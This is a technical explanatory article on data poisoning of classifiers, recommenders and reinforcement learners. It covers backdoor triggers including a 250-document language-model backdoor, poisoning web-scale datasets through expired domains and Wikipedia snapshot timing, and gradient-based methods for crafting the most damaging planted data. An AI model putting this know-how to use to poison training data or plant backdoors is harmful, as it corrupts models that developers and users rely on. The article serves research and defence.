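# Data poisoning of gradient-based learning systems

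## What is data poisoning, and how does a learner come to depend on its data?

Data poisoning means changing or adding training data to alter what a machine-learning model learns. Any system that learns from examples is vulnerable to it, including a spam filter that learns from sorted mail, a shop's recommender that learns from ratings, a game-playing program that learns from its score, and a chatbot that learns from web pages. The attacker does not have to break into anything, because the system's engineers gather the bad data along with the good and train on it as planned.

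According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), the earliest known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and worked against a program that wrote signatures for recognising computer worms. In 2008, researchers attacked spam filters by writing spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter that trained on these messages learned to treat those words as signs of spam, so it began to reject mail that people wanted to read.

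Poisoning changes the model itself during training, so every copy of the model carries the damage. Evasion attacks and prompt injections instead target what a trained model takes as input. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input, for instance by putting stickers on a road sign so that a vision system misreads it. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in text that a language model reads while it works, such as a web page or an email. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. Once the stickers or planted text are removed, the model behaves as it did before.

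When a chatbot repeats a false claim, it can be hard to tell from outside whether the model learned the claim in training or the chatbot found it by live search. Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, discussed a journalist's made-up web post that chatbots went on to cite. This was poisoning if the post had entered a training set, but if the chatbots found it by live search, they were repeating a false source that no model had learned from.

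### From data to parameters

A model, for present purposes, is a formula with adjustable numbers in it. The numbers are its parameters, and large language models have billions of them. Training starts from some initial setting and improves it by small steps. For each training example, the program compares the model's output with the output that the data call for, and a loss function turns the mismatch into a single number, the loss. The program then computes the gradient, which is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters the other way. Doing this for the whole dataset at every step would take too long, so the program usually draws a small batch of examples and averages their gradients. For parameters θ and a batch of n examples with gradients g₁ to gₙ, one step in the plainest form of training is

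θ′ = θ − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

where η, the learning rate, sets how far the parameters move. The data have no other route into the model than that average.

A toy case shows how one bad example can change a model. Suppose a model has a single parameter w, predicts y as w times x, and uses squared error as its loss. Three clean examples, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), all fit w = 1, so their gradients are zero at that value and training would stop. Now an attacker adds a fourth example, (2, 10). The model predicts 2 instead of 10, and the gradient of the squared error is 2 · (2 − 10) · 2 = −32. Averaged over the four examples, the gradient is −8, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the parameter rises from 1 to 1.08. The clean examples no longer fit, and their gradients begin to push w back down. The gradients cancel at w = 34/18, or about 1.89. One example in four has nearly doubled the slope,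 even though the training procedure worked correctly. How far an attacker can move w depends on the size and direction of the bad example's gradient, its share of the batch, and how strongly the clean examples' gradients oppose it.

The form of a training example depends on the learner. A classifier trains on inputs paired with labels, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog". A language model doesn't need people to write labels for its basic training, because it learns to predict the next piece of text, which is already in the data.

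A recommender predicts how a user would rate an item they have not tried, or whether they would click on it. Its data form a large, mostly empty table with a row for each user and a column for each item. One common design gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. These lists are the parameters, and training adjusts them until the predictions match the recorded ratings. Each item's list is used for all users, so one account's ratings can change what other users see.

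Reinforcement learning starts from a different situation, since nobody supplies the learner with correct answers. At each moment it observes a state, such as the position on a game board, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a number. The rule by which it chooses is its policy. A good policy earns a high return, the sum of rewards over time,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

in which the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the subject, illustrates the effect with γ = 0.99: a reward of 1 at the end of a task is worth 0.86 if the learner needs 15 steps to reach it, and 0.84 if it needs 17.

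The value of a state is the return the learner can expect from that state onward under its policy. Many algorithms train an estimate of this value by gradient steps, and most of them update it before the whole return is known. Their training target is the reward that has just arrived plus γ times their current estimate for the next state. This method, called bootstrapping, lets a false reward in poisoned data spread. The reward raises the estimate for one state, and that estimate then enters the targets for all the states that lead to it.

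The policy also influences which data the learner collects next. A classifier's training set usually doesn't depend on what the classifier has learned so far, but a robot that has learned to stay out of a room collects no more data about the room, including data that would show nothing was ever wrong there.

Chatbots combine these kinds of learning. NIST describes how the model InstructGPT was trained first on raw internet text and then on ideal answers. Next, people compared pairs of answers, and a second model learned from the comparisons to predict which answer people prefer. Its predictions served as rewards in a final round of reinforcement learning. An attacker who cannot tamper with the web text may still be able to tamper with the comparisons, because developers often gather them from large numbers of people.

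### Aims, powers, knowledge and budget

Researchers usually sort poisoning attacks by aim. An availability attack tries to make the model useless, as the 2008 spam attack did. It is fairly easy to notice because accuracy on ordinary test data falls. A targeted attack changes the model's behaviour only on chosen inputs, items or states, such as one person's photograph or one product in a recommendation system. A backdoor is behaviour that the model learns from poisoned data and shows only when a chosen trigger is present. NIST counts BadNets, from 2017, as the first backdoor poisoning attack. In BadNets, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. To use a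 backdoor, an attacker must poison the training data and later present the trigger.

Targeted attacks and backdoors can leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, so routine testing is unlikely to reveal them. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to the size of modern networks, which can memorise a few unusual examples without doing noticeably worse on the rest.

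An attacker's powers are the changes they can make to the data. If they control the labels, a targeted attack on a classifier is almost trivial, because they can teach the model the wrong label by inserting several copies of the target with that label. Often, though, attackers don't control the labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to the services that collect malware samples, but antivirus software decides whether the file counts as malicious. In such cases, attackers use clean-label poisoning, in which they alter the input slightly and leave its label correct. Human inspection is a weak defence against this. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of clean-label poisoned examples.

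The attacker's options depend on the type of learner. An attacker can add entire invented users to a recommender's data. With a reinforcement learner, the attacker can alter the rewards that the learner observes during training, which is called reward poisoning, or the states that it observes, perhaps by tampering with a sensor. In every case, the attacker is limited to a feasible set, the data points that they are able to submit. For example, a rating must lie between 1 and 5, and a picture must be a valid image file. In the toy example, the attacker could not submit (2, 10) if the system accepted no value above 5.

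What the attacker knows also matters, because the most damaging data depend on the model that will train on them. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, but may be able to send it queries and read the answers. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical and treats the white-box case mainly as a worst case for testing defences. Much of the research studies gray-box settings, which fall in between. There the attacker might know the type of model and have similar data, but lack the model's parameters. The attacker usually trains a surrogate model as a stand-in for the victim and designs the poison against that. Whether the poison also works on the victim has to be tested by experiment.

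The last limit is the budget, which most papers state as a contamination level, the share of a batch or dataset that the attacker controls. This is a natural measure because the update formula takes an average, but it is not always the right one. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute could use 250 documents to plant a backdoor in every language model they tested, although the larger models trained on far more text. For attacks on rewards, the budget may instead be the total amount by which the attacker changes them.

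Some poisoners are artists or protesters. Artists use the tools Glaze and Nightshade to add invisible distortions to their pictures before AI companies copy them. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026) argues that such sabotage can amount to civil disobedience. In January 2026, a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to hide links to faulty computer code where AI companies' crawlers would collect it (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*).

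### How outsiders reach the data

Much of the poisoning literature assumes that the attacker can get bad data into the training set. This assumption is easy to justify for some systems. A recommender learns from ratings and reviews, and anyone who can open fake accounts can write them. Detectors that guard industrial plants often retrain on live readings from the plant, so corrupted sensors can train them to classify an attack as normal.

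An outsider cannot easily guess which of billions of web pages will end up in a web-scale dataset, but Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker can poison one without guessing. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images afresh, sometimes years after the makers compiled the list. Some of the domain names in those addresses expire in the meantime, and whoever buys one can choose which images later users download from it.

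The team checked the domains in ten such datasets and priced the ones for sale. For 60 US dollars, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or of COYO-700M. LAION-400M lists about 408 million images, so 0.01% of it is roughly 40,000 images. Older datasets had a larger share of their images on expired domains, with more than 6% in PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, and some of the early domains had already expired.

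To test whether people still downloaded the pictures, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their server answered every request for a picture with an error message, so they poisoned none. They also searched two of the datasets for evidence that someone had already used the attack, and found none.

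To test what an attacker could have done, the team replaced pictures in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-and-text model on the result. They could not change the captions, so they replaced pictures whose captions already suited the attack. With 1,000 replacements, or 0.00025% of the dataset, they changed the model's classification of a chosen image in 60% of attempts. They made a safety filter flag a harmless image as obscene in more than 90% of attempts. This is stronger evidence than the price of the domains because it shows how access to the data can affect a trained model. However, each attack targeted a single chosen image, and the poisoned data was not filtered before training. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reasonably notes that AI companies clean and review their data before training, which makes a commercial model a harder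 target than an open dataset.

Wikipedia has a related weakness. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but many training sets use periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia. These snapshots were taken on a predictable schedule, so someone could make a bad edit just before a page was copied, and the edit would stay in the snapshot even after volunteers removed it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues proposed copying pages in random order, or holding edits back long enough for moderators to act.

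For the image lists, their remedy was for the makers to publish a cryptographic hash, or short fingerprint, of each file, which the user's software then checks. The check also rejects a picture that its rightful owner has only resized or saved in another format. Six of the ten datasets have adopted such checks. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper, among them Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes.

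## Why can one analysis cover classifiers, recommenders and reinforcement learners?

Training turns a photograph with a false label, a five-star rating from a fake account and a falsified reward into gradients. Most of the mathematics of poisoning concerns gradients, so it applies to classifiers, recommenders and reinforcement learners as long as they treat gradients in the same way.

### The general update

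Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, describe training in more general terms than the update formula in the last section. At each step, a number of sources send messages to the program. Each message becomes a gradient, an aggregator combines the gradients into one, and an update rule uses the result to move the parameters:

θₜ₊₁ = UPDATE(θₜ, AGG(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ))

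Here θₜ stands for the parameters at step t. In the simplest form of training, AGG takes the average and UPDATE subtracts η times that average from θₜ.

In this analysis, a source of gradients is called a "gradient generation unit". It can be a single data point, a machine or a user account, depending on how finely one divides the system. For an ordinary image classifier, the natural unit is a labelled picture. In federated learning, where many machines keep their own data and send only gradients to a central server, the unit is a machine. On a social media platform, it may be an account, including everything its owner has liked or watched.

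The contamination level depends on the unit being counted. Suppose 1,000 honest accounts have each rated 10 films, and an attacker opens one account and rates 100. The attacker controls about 0.1% of the accounts but 1% of the ratings. If the platform gives every rating equal weight, the 1% figure better reflects the attacker's influence.

It also matters who computes the gradient. In federated learning, a dishonest participant can send any list of numbers as its gradient, which researchers call a gradient attack. A data poisoner can only submit data, and the platform's own program then computes the gradient correctly. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) says that recommenders typically work this way, because users' views, likes and shares go to a central authority. Data poisoning leaves the attacker less freedom,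 but it is harder to prove. A poisoner can let others inspect the whole dataset and show that every calculation was right. Where a question has no agreed answer, such as which posts count as hateful, they can also insist that the data are sincere.

### Four gradients side by side

Linear regression multiplies each feature of an input x by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the prediction w·x. Take half the squared error, ½(w·x − y)², as the loss; the half only cancels a factor of 2. The gradient is then

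(w·x − y) x

which is a number, the error, multiplied by a direction, the input. The label y appears only in the number. If an attacker adds δ to the label, the gradient changes by −δx, and because training steps against the gradient, the weights move by an extra ηδx. In a batch of n examples the extra movement is ηδx/n. It does not depend on the other examples in the batch or on how well the model already fits.

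For a neural network with output f(x), the gradient of the same loss is (f(x) − y)∇f(x), where ∇f(x) is the direction in parameter space that increases f(x) fastest. Classifiers that output probabilities have a similar gradient. In logistic regression, the simplest of them, it is (p − y)x, where y is 0 or 1 and p is the predicted probability that y is 1. An attacker who flips a label from 0 to 1 sets δ to 1.

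Matrix factorisation, the recommender design from the last section, gives each user a list u and each item a list v, and predicts the rating u·v. If the recorded rating is m, the gradient is (u·v − m)u for the item's list and (u·v − m)v for the user's list. Adding δ to a rating moves the item's list by an extra ηδu, towards the list of the user who gave the rating. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, build their attack on sums of such terms over honest and invented users. The program learns an invented user's list from that user's other ratings, so the attacker can influence the direction of the push as well as its size, for instance by first giving high ratings to the films that a certain group of viewers likes.

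Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning that trains an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural network for this estimate and trained it to play seven video games from screen pixels. The target for Q(s, a) is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted estimate for the best action a′ in the next state s′. If the target is held fixed during differentiation, the gradient has the same form as in regression, with the reward as part of the label. In the simplest version, Q is a table with one entry for each state-action pair. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, show that in this version a poisoned reward r + δ moves the entry by an extra δ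 times the learning rate.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. The earliest, REINFORCE, plays through a whole episode before updating the policy. It then makes each action more likely if the return that followed was positive and less likely if it was negative, as *Reinforcement Learning* explains. Let pₖ be the probability the policy gave to the action at step k, and Gₖ the discounted return from step k onward. REINFORCE moves the parameters by η times the sum of γᵏ⁻¹Gₖ∇log pₖ over the steps of the episode.

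A reward at step j counts towards the returns of steps 1 to j. If an attacker adds δ to it, Gₖ changes by γʲ⁻ᵏδ for each k from 1 to j. Multiplying by γᵏ⁻¹ gives γʲ⁻¹δ, which does not depend on k. The false reward therefore adds the same amount to the coefficient of the direction for every action up to step j, and leaves the coefficients for later actions unchanged. With γ = 0.99, an extra 10 at the third step adds about 9.8 for each of the first three actions, even if only the third was related to the reward.

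| Learner | Gradient from one example (for REINFORCE, one episode) | Number the attacker alters by δ | Extra movement of the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | (w·x − y) x | label y | ηδ x |
| Matrix factorisation (item's list) | (u·v − m) u | rating m | ηδ u |
| Q-learning | (Q(s, a) − r − γ max Q(s′, a′)) ∇Q(s, a) | reward r | ηδ ∇Q(s, a) |
| REINFORCE | −Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹Gₖ ∇log pₖ | reward at step j | ηγʲ⁻¹δ Σₖ≤ⱼ ∇log pₖ |

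In regression, matrix factorisation and Q-learning, the number in front of the direction is an error, which shrinks as the prediction approaches its target. In the REINFORCE row, that number is the return, which need not shrink. Programmers sometimes subtract a baseline from the return to make the steps less erratic, as *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes. If the baseline is an average of recent returns, an attacker who adds the same amount to every return soon has no effect, because the baseline rises by that amount too.

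The same false click can belong to different rows of the table, depending on how the recommender is trained. A company might treat clicks as ratings and factorise the ratings matrix, or it might use reinforcement learning. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) describes the second case, with the user as the state, the recommended item as the action and the click as the reward. An attacker could also falsify the state, for example by raising a teenager's recorded age. The last column of the table does not cover this change, because altering an input or a state changes the direction as well as the number, and the effect is no longer proportional to δ.

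### Nine honest labels and one planted label

An attacker usually cares less about one step than about where training ends. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter θ, which is also its prediction, and the loss for an example with label y is ½(θ − y)². The gradient is then θ − y. Training starts at θ = 0 with nine examples labelled 1, so each has a gradient of −1. With only these examples, θ would rise to 1. The attacker adds a tenth example with the label −9, whose gradient is +9. The ten gradients now average 0, so θ stays at 0. Training from a different starting point would still move θ toward 0, because the average gradient is θ minus the average label, and the average label is now 0.

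Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, state the general condition. If the attacker controls a share λ of the data, and wants training to come to rest at parameters w, the gradients at w must cancel:

(1 − λ) · (average clean gradient) + λ · (average poison gradient) = 0

In the example, λ is 0.1 and the clean gradient at 0 is −1, so the poison gradient has to be 9. With one planted example in a hundred, it would have to be 99, which a label of −99 produces. For squared-error regression with no limits on the data, Lu and colleagues show that an attacker with any share above zero can satisfy the condition. They relate this result to the breakdown point, which in robust statistics is the smallest share of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. A single bad value can do this to a plain average.

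Now suppose the system rejects labels outside the range −1 to 1. The attacker can do the most damage by planting −1, and training then gives θ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 instead of 1. To bring θ down to 0, the attacker would need as many planted labels as honest ones. The attacker's power, which hardly depended on the budget without the limit, now grows in proportion to it.

However, limiting labels works only if the rest of the gradient is limited too. Suppose the model predicts θx, all the honest examples have x = 1, and the attacker adds an example with x = 9 and the permitted label −1. At θ = 0, the gradient of this example is (0 + 1) · 9 = 9, and learning stops just as before. Similarly, in recommenders, a cap of five stars limits the error, but the size of the update to an item also depends on the length of the user's list.

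Classifiers often have some protection built into the loss. Suppose an attacker wants logistic regression to end with larger weights than the clean data would produce. A planted example pushes the weights outward only while the model classifies it correctly, and the push fades as the model becomes more confident. Lu and colleagues measure the push by multiplying the gradient by the weights, and find that it never exceeds about 0.28, however large the input. If the clean examples pull inward with an average strength of 0.028, the attacker needs at least one planted example for every ten clean ones, whatever the planted examples contain. Misclassified examples push the weights inward with no such limit, so the attacker can still reach some other weight settings with a tiny share of planted examples.

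The example also describes a reinforcement learner if rewards replace the labels. Suppose the learner chooses between two actions, left and right, and the game then ends. Left always earns 1 and right always earns 0.5. The learner tries left ten times, and the attacker changes one of the ten rewards to −9. The estimate for left settles at 0 instead of 1, so a learner that picks the action with the higher estimate goes right. If the program first clips every reward to the range −1 to 1, the estimate for left is 0.8 and the learner still goes left.

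Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1. They did this to use one learning rate for games with very different scores, not for security. Their rule would change the −9 to −1, but it would also raise the genuine 0.5 for going right to 1. Since left is only at 0.8, the attack would still succeed. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) warns that clipped rewards can lead to qualitatively different behaviour even without an attacker.

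When the task continues after each action, the estimates add up future rewards, so changes an attacker makes to those rewards add up too. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in tabular Q-learning under standard conditions on the learning rate, if the attacker can change each reward by at most Δ, the estimates eventually stay within Δ/(1 − γ) of their correct values. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, that is 10Δ.

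### Six assumptions

The tidy result of the nine-and-one example depends on six conditions that real learners often break. One is that the learner averages all the gradients. Multi-Krum, a method of robust aggregation, discards the gradients that lie furthest from their neighbours and averages the rest. With ten gradients and a tolerance for 10% bad ones, it keeps seven. In the example, none of the seven would be poisoned, and θ would go to 1 as it would without the attack. The update rule can also change the result. Adam, a widely used rule, rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients, so a huge gradient no longer causes a huge step. The last column of the table would therefore not hold under Adam, but the cancellation would, because an average gradient of zero is still zero after rescaling.

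Some feasible data point must also produce the gradient that the attacker wants. The limit on labels broke this condition, since no label between −1 and 1 gives a gradient of 9 at θ = 0 when the input is 1. Images raise the same problem. Bouaziz and colleagues worked with pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so an attacker can choose 3,072 numbers, far fewer than a typical network has parameters. The gradients that valid pictures can produce are a subset of those that arbitrary inputs can produce, which are a subset of all conceivable gradients. The most damaging gradient may therefore be one that no valid picture can produce. In the team's experiments, attacks were weaker when the feasible set was tighter.

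Another assumption is that the data do not depend on what the learner does. This fails in the two-action game, as it did for the robot that stayed out of a room. Once the estimate for left has dropped to 0, the learner goes left only when it tries an action at random.

This dependence can also work against the attacker. Sun and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a learner to earn as little as possible, and steers it towards an action with a poor immediate reward. Some steps later, that action leads to a state with a much higher reward than the learner would otherwise have found. In some of their experiments, random poisoning helped the learner. An attacker whose target is still exploring also has to act before the later data exist, and so can't study all the data first, as the poisoner of a finished dataset can.

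Regression and matrix factorisation train on recorded labels and ratings, which stay fixed, whereas Q-learning computes its targets partly from its own current estimates (bootstrapping), so they change during training. Suppose state A leads to state B with no reward, B then earns 1 and ends the game, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The correct estimates are 1 for B and 0.9 for A. If an attacker lowers the estimate for B to 0, the target for A also falls to 0, even though every recorded reward in A is genuine. An analyst who treated 0.9 as a fixed label for A would miss this. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* describes standard Q-learning as an update rule with no corresponding objective function, so there may be no single loss whose minimum an analyst could study.

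Moving targets and self-gathered data are separate problems, though they often occur together. Q-learning can run on a fixed set of records that someone else collected, in which case the targets change during training but the data don't. REINFORCE without a baseline learns from observed returns, so its targets don't depend on its own estimates, but the returns it observes do depend on its policy.

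Most published attacks assume that the attacker knows the learner or can imitate it. Li and colleagues give their attacker full knowledge of the recommender's algorithm and its settings. In the attack by Bouaziz and colleagues, the attacker sees the current parameters at every step but not the honest batch, so it estimates the batch's gradients from similar data. A wrong guess can weaken an attack. If the attacker in the example believes there are nine honest labels when there are really 99, the planted −9 moves the solution only from 1 to 0.9. Sun and colleagues tested an attacker who knew which algorithm the learner used but could not see its policy, and so trained an imitation on the same observations. The poison still worked, but less well than when the attacker could see the real policy.

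The last assumption is that the order of the data, the initial parameters and the training settings stay the same. Suppose the program in the example goes through the ten labels once, one at a time, starting from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. The final θ is about 0.26 if the planted label comes first and about −0.35 if it comes last. Settings may also change in response to the poison. Many developers keep the version of the model that did best on held-out data, which can discard some of the damage from later steps. Bouaziz and colleagues found that this kind of early stopping limited the effects of their attack.

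### What each argument needs

Calculating a single step requires only averaging and a plain update rule, though an attacker who wants to use the calculation must also know the direction that the altered number will multiply. When the program takes a step, the data have arrived and the target has a definite value. A Q-learner's target will change later, but this doesn't affect the current step, so all four learners fit into one table.

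Cancellation is more demanding, because the clean gradient at the attacker's chosen parameters must be the same whatever path training took to reach them. This requires fixed targets and data that do not depend on the learner's behaviour, as well as averaging and a feasible data point that produces the right gradient. To exploit cancellation, an attacker must also know enough to compute it. The argument is just as useful for showing that an attack is impossible, and that result does not depend on what the attacker knows, because if no feasible data can make the gradients cancel, a better-informed attacker cannot do it either. Neural networks may have many sets of parameters at which the gradients cancel, and the order of the data, the starting point and the training settings help determine which of them training reaches, if any.

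Attackers who fix their poison in advance depend on nearly all the assumptions at once, because they have to predict the outcome of the whole training run. Those who can revise the poison during training have less to predict but need more access. The attacks of Bouaziz and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues are of this second kind, so they show more about what poisoning can do in the worst case than about what an outsider could do by planting a web page before training.

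Some results about dishonest machines carry over to dishonest data, depending on which gradients the data can produce. The equivalence that Farhadkhani and colleagues proved between the two also requires a constant learning rate, a guarantee that honest users who supply enough data will get the models they want, and convex losses, which rule out the usual neural networks.

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to the data can alter some property of the model, and it holds however much the attacker knows. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows everything, and at each training step computes a region that contains every set of parameters the poisoned data could lead to. The method is for supervised learning, where the dataset and its labels exist before training starts. The paper states that its certificates are valid only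 when the order of the data, the initial parameters and the settings are fixed. The method could relax these conditions, but it would need more computation and give looser bounds. Without that change, a developer who reshuffles the data and trains again needs a new certificate.

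## How is the most damaging data worked out?

With the cancellation condition, an attacker can check which planted data would bring training to rest at a chosen set of parameters. Most attackers have no particular parameters in mind. They want the trained model to make many mistakes, or to misread one photograph, and any parameters that do this will serve. Finding the best data for such an aim is a bilevel problem, an optimisation over data whose objective depends on the result of another optimisation, the training:

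choose planted data P from the feasible set to maximise A(θ\*), where θ\* minimises the training loss on the clean data and P together

A is the attacker's score. In an availability attack, it is usually the loss on clean examples the attacker set aside. In a targeted attack, it might be the model's confidence when it assigns the attacker's label to a chosen picture.

The most damaging P is hard to find because P affects the score only through θ\*, and every candidate P has its own θ\*. A 28 × 28 greyscale picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. To learn by trial which pixels to lighten and which to darken, an attacker would have to train the model once with the unaltered picture and once more for each pixel. This takes 785 training runs for the first change to the picture and another 785 for the second.

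### How trained parameters respond to one example

Calculus gives the same information from a single run, provided that training has finished. At the trained parameters the gradient of the total loss is zero. Write this gradient as G(θ, x), where x is the planted input, and suppose the attacker moves x slightly. The gradient at the old parameters is no longer zero, so retraining shifts θ until it is. The two changes in G have to cancel:

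H · dθ/dx + ∂G/∂x = 0, and so dθ/dx = −H⁻¹ · ∂G/∂x

Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss. Its entries are the rates at which each part of the gradient changes as each parameter changes. The chain rule then gives the effect on the attacker's score:

dA/dx = ∇A · dθ/dx = −∇A · H⁻¹ · ∂G/∂x

The attacker moves x a little in the direction that raises A, retrains, and repeats. If a step takes x outside the feasible set, the attacker puts it back at the nearest point inside. (Some attacks on recommenders leave out part of this chain of derivatives.)

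In the earlier example, the model predicts y as w times x and trains on the clean examples (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) and the planted example (2, 10). Training settles at w = 34/18, or 1.89. With half the squared error as the loss, H is the sum of the squared inputs, 1 + 4 + 9 + 4 = 18. The planted example's gradient is (wx − y)x, and its derivative with respect to x is 2wx − y, about −2.44. The formula gives dw/dx = 2.44/18 = 0.136. Moving x from 2 to 2.1 should therefore raise w by about 0.014, and retraining raises it by 0.012. The clean examples contribute 14 of the 18 in H, which limits how far the planted example can move w. With ten copies of each clean example, H would be 144 and dw/dx would drop to 0.039.

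Now let the score be the loss on the clean example (3, 3), which grows as w moves away from 1. Repeated small steps carry x from 2 to about 2.6, where w peaks at 1.93. Beyond that, w falls because the line through the planted example becomes less steep. The loss is more than four times as high at x = −5.4, where the trained slope is −0.93. An attacker who starts at 2 and takes only small steps that increase the loss will never get there, because the loss drops to zero at x = 0 on the way. Even in a problem with one parameter, the method finds a good answer near its starting point and can miss a much better one.

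Like the cancellation condition, the formula relies on averaging, fixed labels, and data that do not depend on the learner. It also needs the knowledge assumption, because the attacker has to compute H. In regression, the order of the data and the starting point do not matter, because every run that finishes ends at the same minimum. A neural network can end at many minima, and the formula only describes how one of them shifts.

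The other obstacle is the memory and computation required. A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries, and inverting it takes a number of operations that grows as p³. For a small image network with 450,000 parameters, the Hessian has about 200 billion entries.

### Attacks on models that reach a single optimum

The first attacks of this kind avoided both problems by targeting simple models. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a gap between them as it can. At the optimum, the training points fall into three groups: those on the edge of the gap, those inside it or on the wrong side, and those beyond it on the correct side, which have no effect on the boundary. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, noticed that the solution changes smoothly as a planted point moves, as long as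 no point changes group. They could then differentiate the conditions for the optimum and calculate how the solution responds to the planted point by solving a small set of linear equations.

Biggio and colleagues copied a training point from one class, gave it the other class's label, and moved it up the gradient in small fixed steps, updating the SVM after each. They kept the steps small because a large one could have pushed some point into a different group and made the gradient wrong. With 100 training images of two handwritten digits, a single planted image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20% in the runs they showed. Flipping the label without moving the point raised it much less. The planted images changed visibly. For example, the lower stroke of a 7 straightened to resemble a 1. The attacker had the whole training set, an assumption they called generally unrealistic, and they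 presented the result as a worst case.

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) describes the same gradient ascent for regression with many planted points. The attacker adjusts one point at a time, keeping it within the permitted range, and cycles through the points until the score stops improving.

Statisticians had known the response formula since the 1970s as the influence function. It gives the change in fitted parameters when one example counts for slightly more than the others, which is −H⁻¹ times that example's gradient. Changing an example amounts to moving weight from the old version to the new one, so the same function covers poisoning. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, showed that for continuous data such as pixels this leads to the attack of Biggio and colleagues. They also reduced the computation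 required. An attacker needs only the product of H⁻¹ with one vector, and can approximate it from repeated products of H with vectors, without writing out H. Each of these products takes about as much computation as a gradient.

Influence functions are exact only for tiny changes. In the example above, the planted point's gradient is −12.4, so removing it should lower w by an estimated 12.4/18, or 0.69. The actual fall is 0.89, because removing the point also lowers H from 18 to 14. When Koh and Liang removed training images from a larger model, a small convolutional network that had not finished training, the predicted and actual changes in loss still had a correlation of 0.86. The plain estimate failed for an SVM, whose loss has a sharp corner, so they replaced that loss with a smooth approximation.

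One attack targeted a large image network that told dogs from fish, with 1,800 training pictures. The researchers designed a separate attack for each of the 591 test images that the network had classified correctly. Altering one training picture flipped the network's answer on 57% of these images, altering two flipped it on 77%, and altering ten flipped it on all but one.

These rates come from a setting that favours the attacker. Only the network's last layer was trained on the poisoned data, which makes the problem a logistic regression with a single optimum. A new starting point or data order would therefore hardly matter. The alterations were also too small to change any picture's 8-bit colour values, so they were impossible to see, but saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase them. An attacker who had to submit such files would need larger changes.

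### Differentiating through the training run

Unrolling does not require training to reach an optimum. It treats training as a long calculation and differentiates every step. If one step is θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηG(θₜ, x), the response to the planted input builds up by the rule

dθₜ₊₁/dx = (1 − ηH) · dθₜ/dx − η · ∂G/∂x

The starting parameters do not depend on x, so the response begins at zero. In the example, with w starting at 1 and η = 0.01, the response is 0.06 after one step and 0.10 after two. It converges to 0.136, the value from the inverse-Hessian formula.

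Going backwards through these steps takes less computation when there are many pixels, but it requires the parameters from every step, which can fill a computer's memory. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) recovers these parameters by running gradient descent in reverse, and stops training early, after 60 to 200 steps. On spam data, when the attacker controlled about 15% of the training set, the error rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and to 25% for a small neural network.

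Muñoz-González and colleagues also attacked a deeper network, with more than 450,000 parameters. Planting 10 images among 1,000 digits barely changed its error, while the same number raised a logistic classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%. Images designed against the logistic classifier had no effect on the deep network, and images designed against the deep network harmed the logistic classifier no more than random label flips did. The team cautiously concluded that deep networks might be more resilient.

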